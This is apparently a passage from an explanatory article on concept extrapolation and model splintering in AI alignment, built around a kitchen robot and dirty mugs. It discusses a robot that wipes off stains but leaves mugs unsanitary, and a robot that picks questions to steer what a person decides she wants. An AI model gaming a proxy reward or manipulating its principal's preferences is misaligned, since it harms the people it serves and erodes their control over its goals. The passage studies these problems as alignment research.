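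A robot rarely knows exactly which features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that it can use its own features instead if a linear translation turns them into hers, both for what happens and for what she believes. For example, a robot with the features "stained" and "unsanitary" can express her "dirty" if it equals 0.3 × stained + 0.7 × unsanitary. But if she calls a mug dirty when it is stained, unsanitary or both, no pair of weights works. Each feature would need a weight of 1, which would make a mug with both twice as dirty. Adding a third feature, "stained and unsanitary", with a weight of −1 would fix this.

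Extra features therefore make a translation easier to find, but they also give the robot more weights to learn. With the third feature, the robot needs separate evidence about stained mugs, unsanitary mugs and mugs that are both. The robot's model can safely replace the true one only if the robot's model is also complete.

Lang and Forré propose using the internal features of large pretrained models, which may be rich enough to include many human concepts. They compare this with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that translate a language model's internal numbers into features people can interpret. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave tests with real human feedback to later work.

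### Do examples fix how a concept extends?

Even a perfect record of what the person calls dirty today may not settle what she will say about a new kind of mug. Suppose a new dishwasher leaves the mugs sterile but covered in a white film of limescale. She may never have considered whether limescale counts as dirt, and she could reasonably extend the concept either way, depending on her purpose. She may decide that it doesn't count if she is preparing for a health inspection, but that it does if she is setting the table for guests.

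This matters for *ontology identification*, the attempt to find a person's concepts inside a model that a machine has learned. Designers might hope to do this automatically, with a limited set of plain factual examples such as "this mug is clean". These examples contain nothing about the person's purposes, so it is hard to see how they could settle new cases that depend on those purposes.

One version of this argument assumes that a method has two guarantees. Given correct examples, it never labels a mug clean when it isn't, and it always finds at least one clean mug that the examples didn't cover. Since its new labels are correct, the designers can add them to the examples and run the method again. If they can keep doing this, the method eventually labels every possible clean mug, including ones with limescale and ones with coatings that nobody has invented yet. To avoid extending the concept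 too far, the method would have to stop where the person would rethink what she means by "clean", and finding that point also requires knowledge of her purposes.

There are several good replies. The method can leave some mugs unlabelled, and the robot can plan around them. If the robot isn't sure whether limescale matters, it can fetch a mug without any. Many cases also have a clear answer even though the person can't judge them. She can't see whether a mug has bacteria in it, but how to label such a mug doesn't depend on what she wants it for.

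The guarantees are also very strong, since they have to hold in every round, including rounds that reach limescale. Anyone who thinks limescale is open to interpretation has reason to doubt that a method could offer such guarantees there, so it isn't surprising that assuming them leads to strange results. Without them, a method might extend "clean" from white mugs to mugs of every colour and then stop.

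Defenders of the argument can answer that even this step uses some knowledge of human purposes. What people use mugs for explains why colour doesn't affect whether a mug is clean, and a method needs some reason to treat limescale differently from blue glaze. The argument is informal and doesn't amount to a proof. It gives good reason to think that examples alone won't settle whether a mug with limescale is clean, but weaker reason to think that examples alone can't safely extend a concept at all.

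### Noticing a split and asking about it

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the rocket example, uses the term *model splintering* when concepts that worked in one model of the world break down in another. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he places small changes of setting and changes of ontology on one continuum. If a robot moves from a home to a hospital, stains and bacteria may no longer go together, even though the robot's ontology hasn't changed. The cause still matters for prevention, since designers can watch for unfamiliar surroundings when the setting changes and control updates to the robot's concepts when the ontology changes.

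A split doesn't always change what the robot should do. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that learns to make people happy from their clicks on "I'm happy with that interaction". The AI later notices that people who click also smile. Its reward could now depend on clicks or smiles, but as long as the two go together, it can pursue either. The choice matters when someone smiles but leaves without clicking, or clicks at random out of boredom.

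The AI's own actions can also separate the two features. In the kitchen, stains and bacteria may have occurred together because people always washed mugs in hot water. A robot that aims only to remove stains might find that wiping with a damp cloth is quicker, and leave many mugs unsanitary even though their stains are gone.

*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a way to measure how much a split matters. Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r), which is higher if r fits the labelled examples and is simple. Let m(r) be the highest expected score the robot could get if r were its reward. The measure is

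Σ f(r) × m(r) − m(Σ f(r) × r)

The first part is the weighted sum of the best scores the robot could get by pursuing each reward separately. The second is the best score it can get by pursuing a weighted mixture of them all.

Suppose one candidate reward gives 1 point for each stained mug washed, the other gives 1 point for each unsanitary mug washed, and each has a weight of 0.5. Four mugs are only stained, four are only unsanitary, and the robot has time to wash four. It could score 4 under either reward, so the first part is 4. Under the mixture, any mug it washes earns half a point, so the second part is 2 and the measure is 2. If it had time to wash all eight mugs, both parts would be 4 and the measure would be 0, because the robot wouldn't need to know which reward was right. The measure would also be 0 if nobody had included "unsanitary" among the candidates, so it can't detect a concept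 that the robot lacks.

When the measure is high, the robot can act cautiously or ask. A cautious robot could maximise whichever score is lower, so it would wash two mugs of each kind. If it asks, it should choose the question that best separates the conflicting rewards, such as whether a stained mug that someone has just boiled belongs in the sink. These proposals come with illustrations but no experiments. *Immobile AI makes a move* (Armstrong, 2021) presents ontology change and model splintering as a topic for a research subproject.

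Asking works less well if the person hasn't decided what she means. "Would you give this mug to a guest?" may lead her to count stains as dirt, while "Is this mug safe to drink from?" may lead her to ignore them. A robot that can predict both answers can choose her goal by choosing the question. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests training an AI on labelled examples of manipulative and honest questions. It also acknowledges that a capable enough AI could predict and steer the labels too, and would eventually have to extend the reward by its own judgement.

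A kitchen robot can ask both questions. The person may reply that unsanitary mugs always go in the sink, but stained ones go there only when guests are coming. The robot will then need a predicate for guests.
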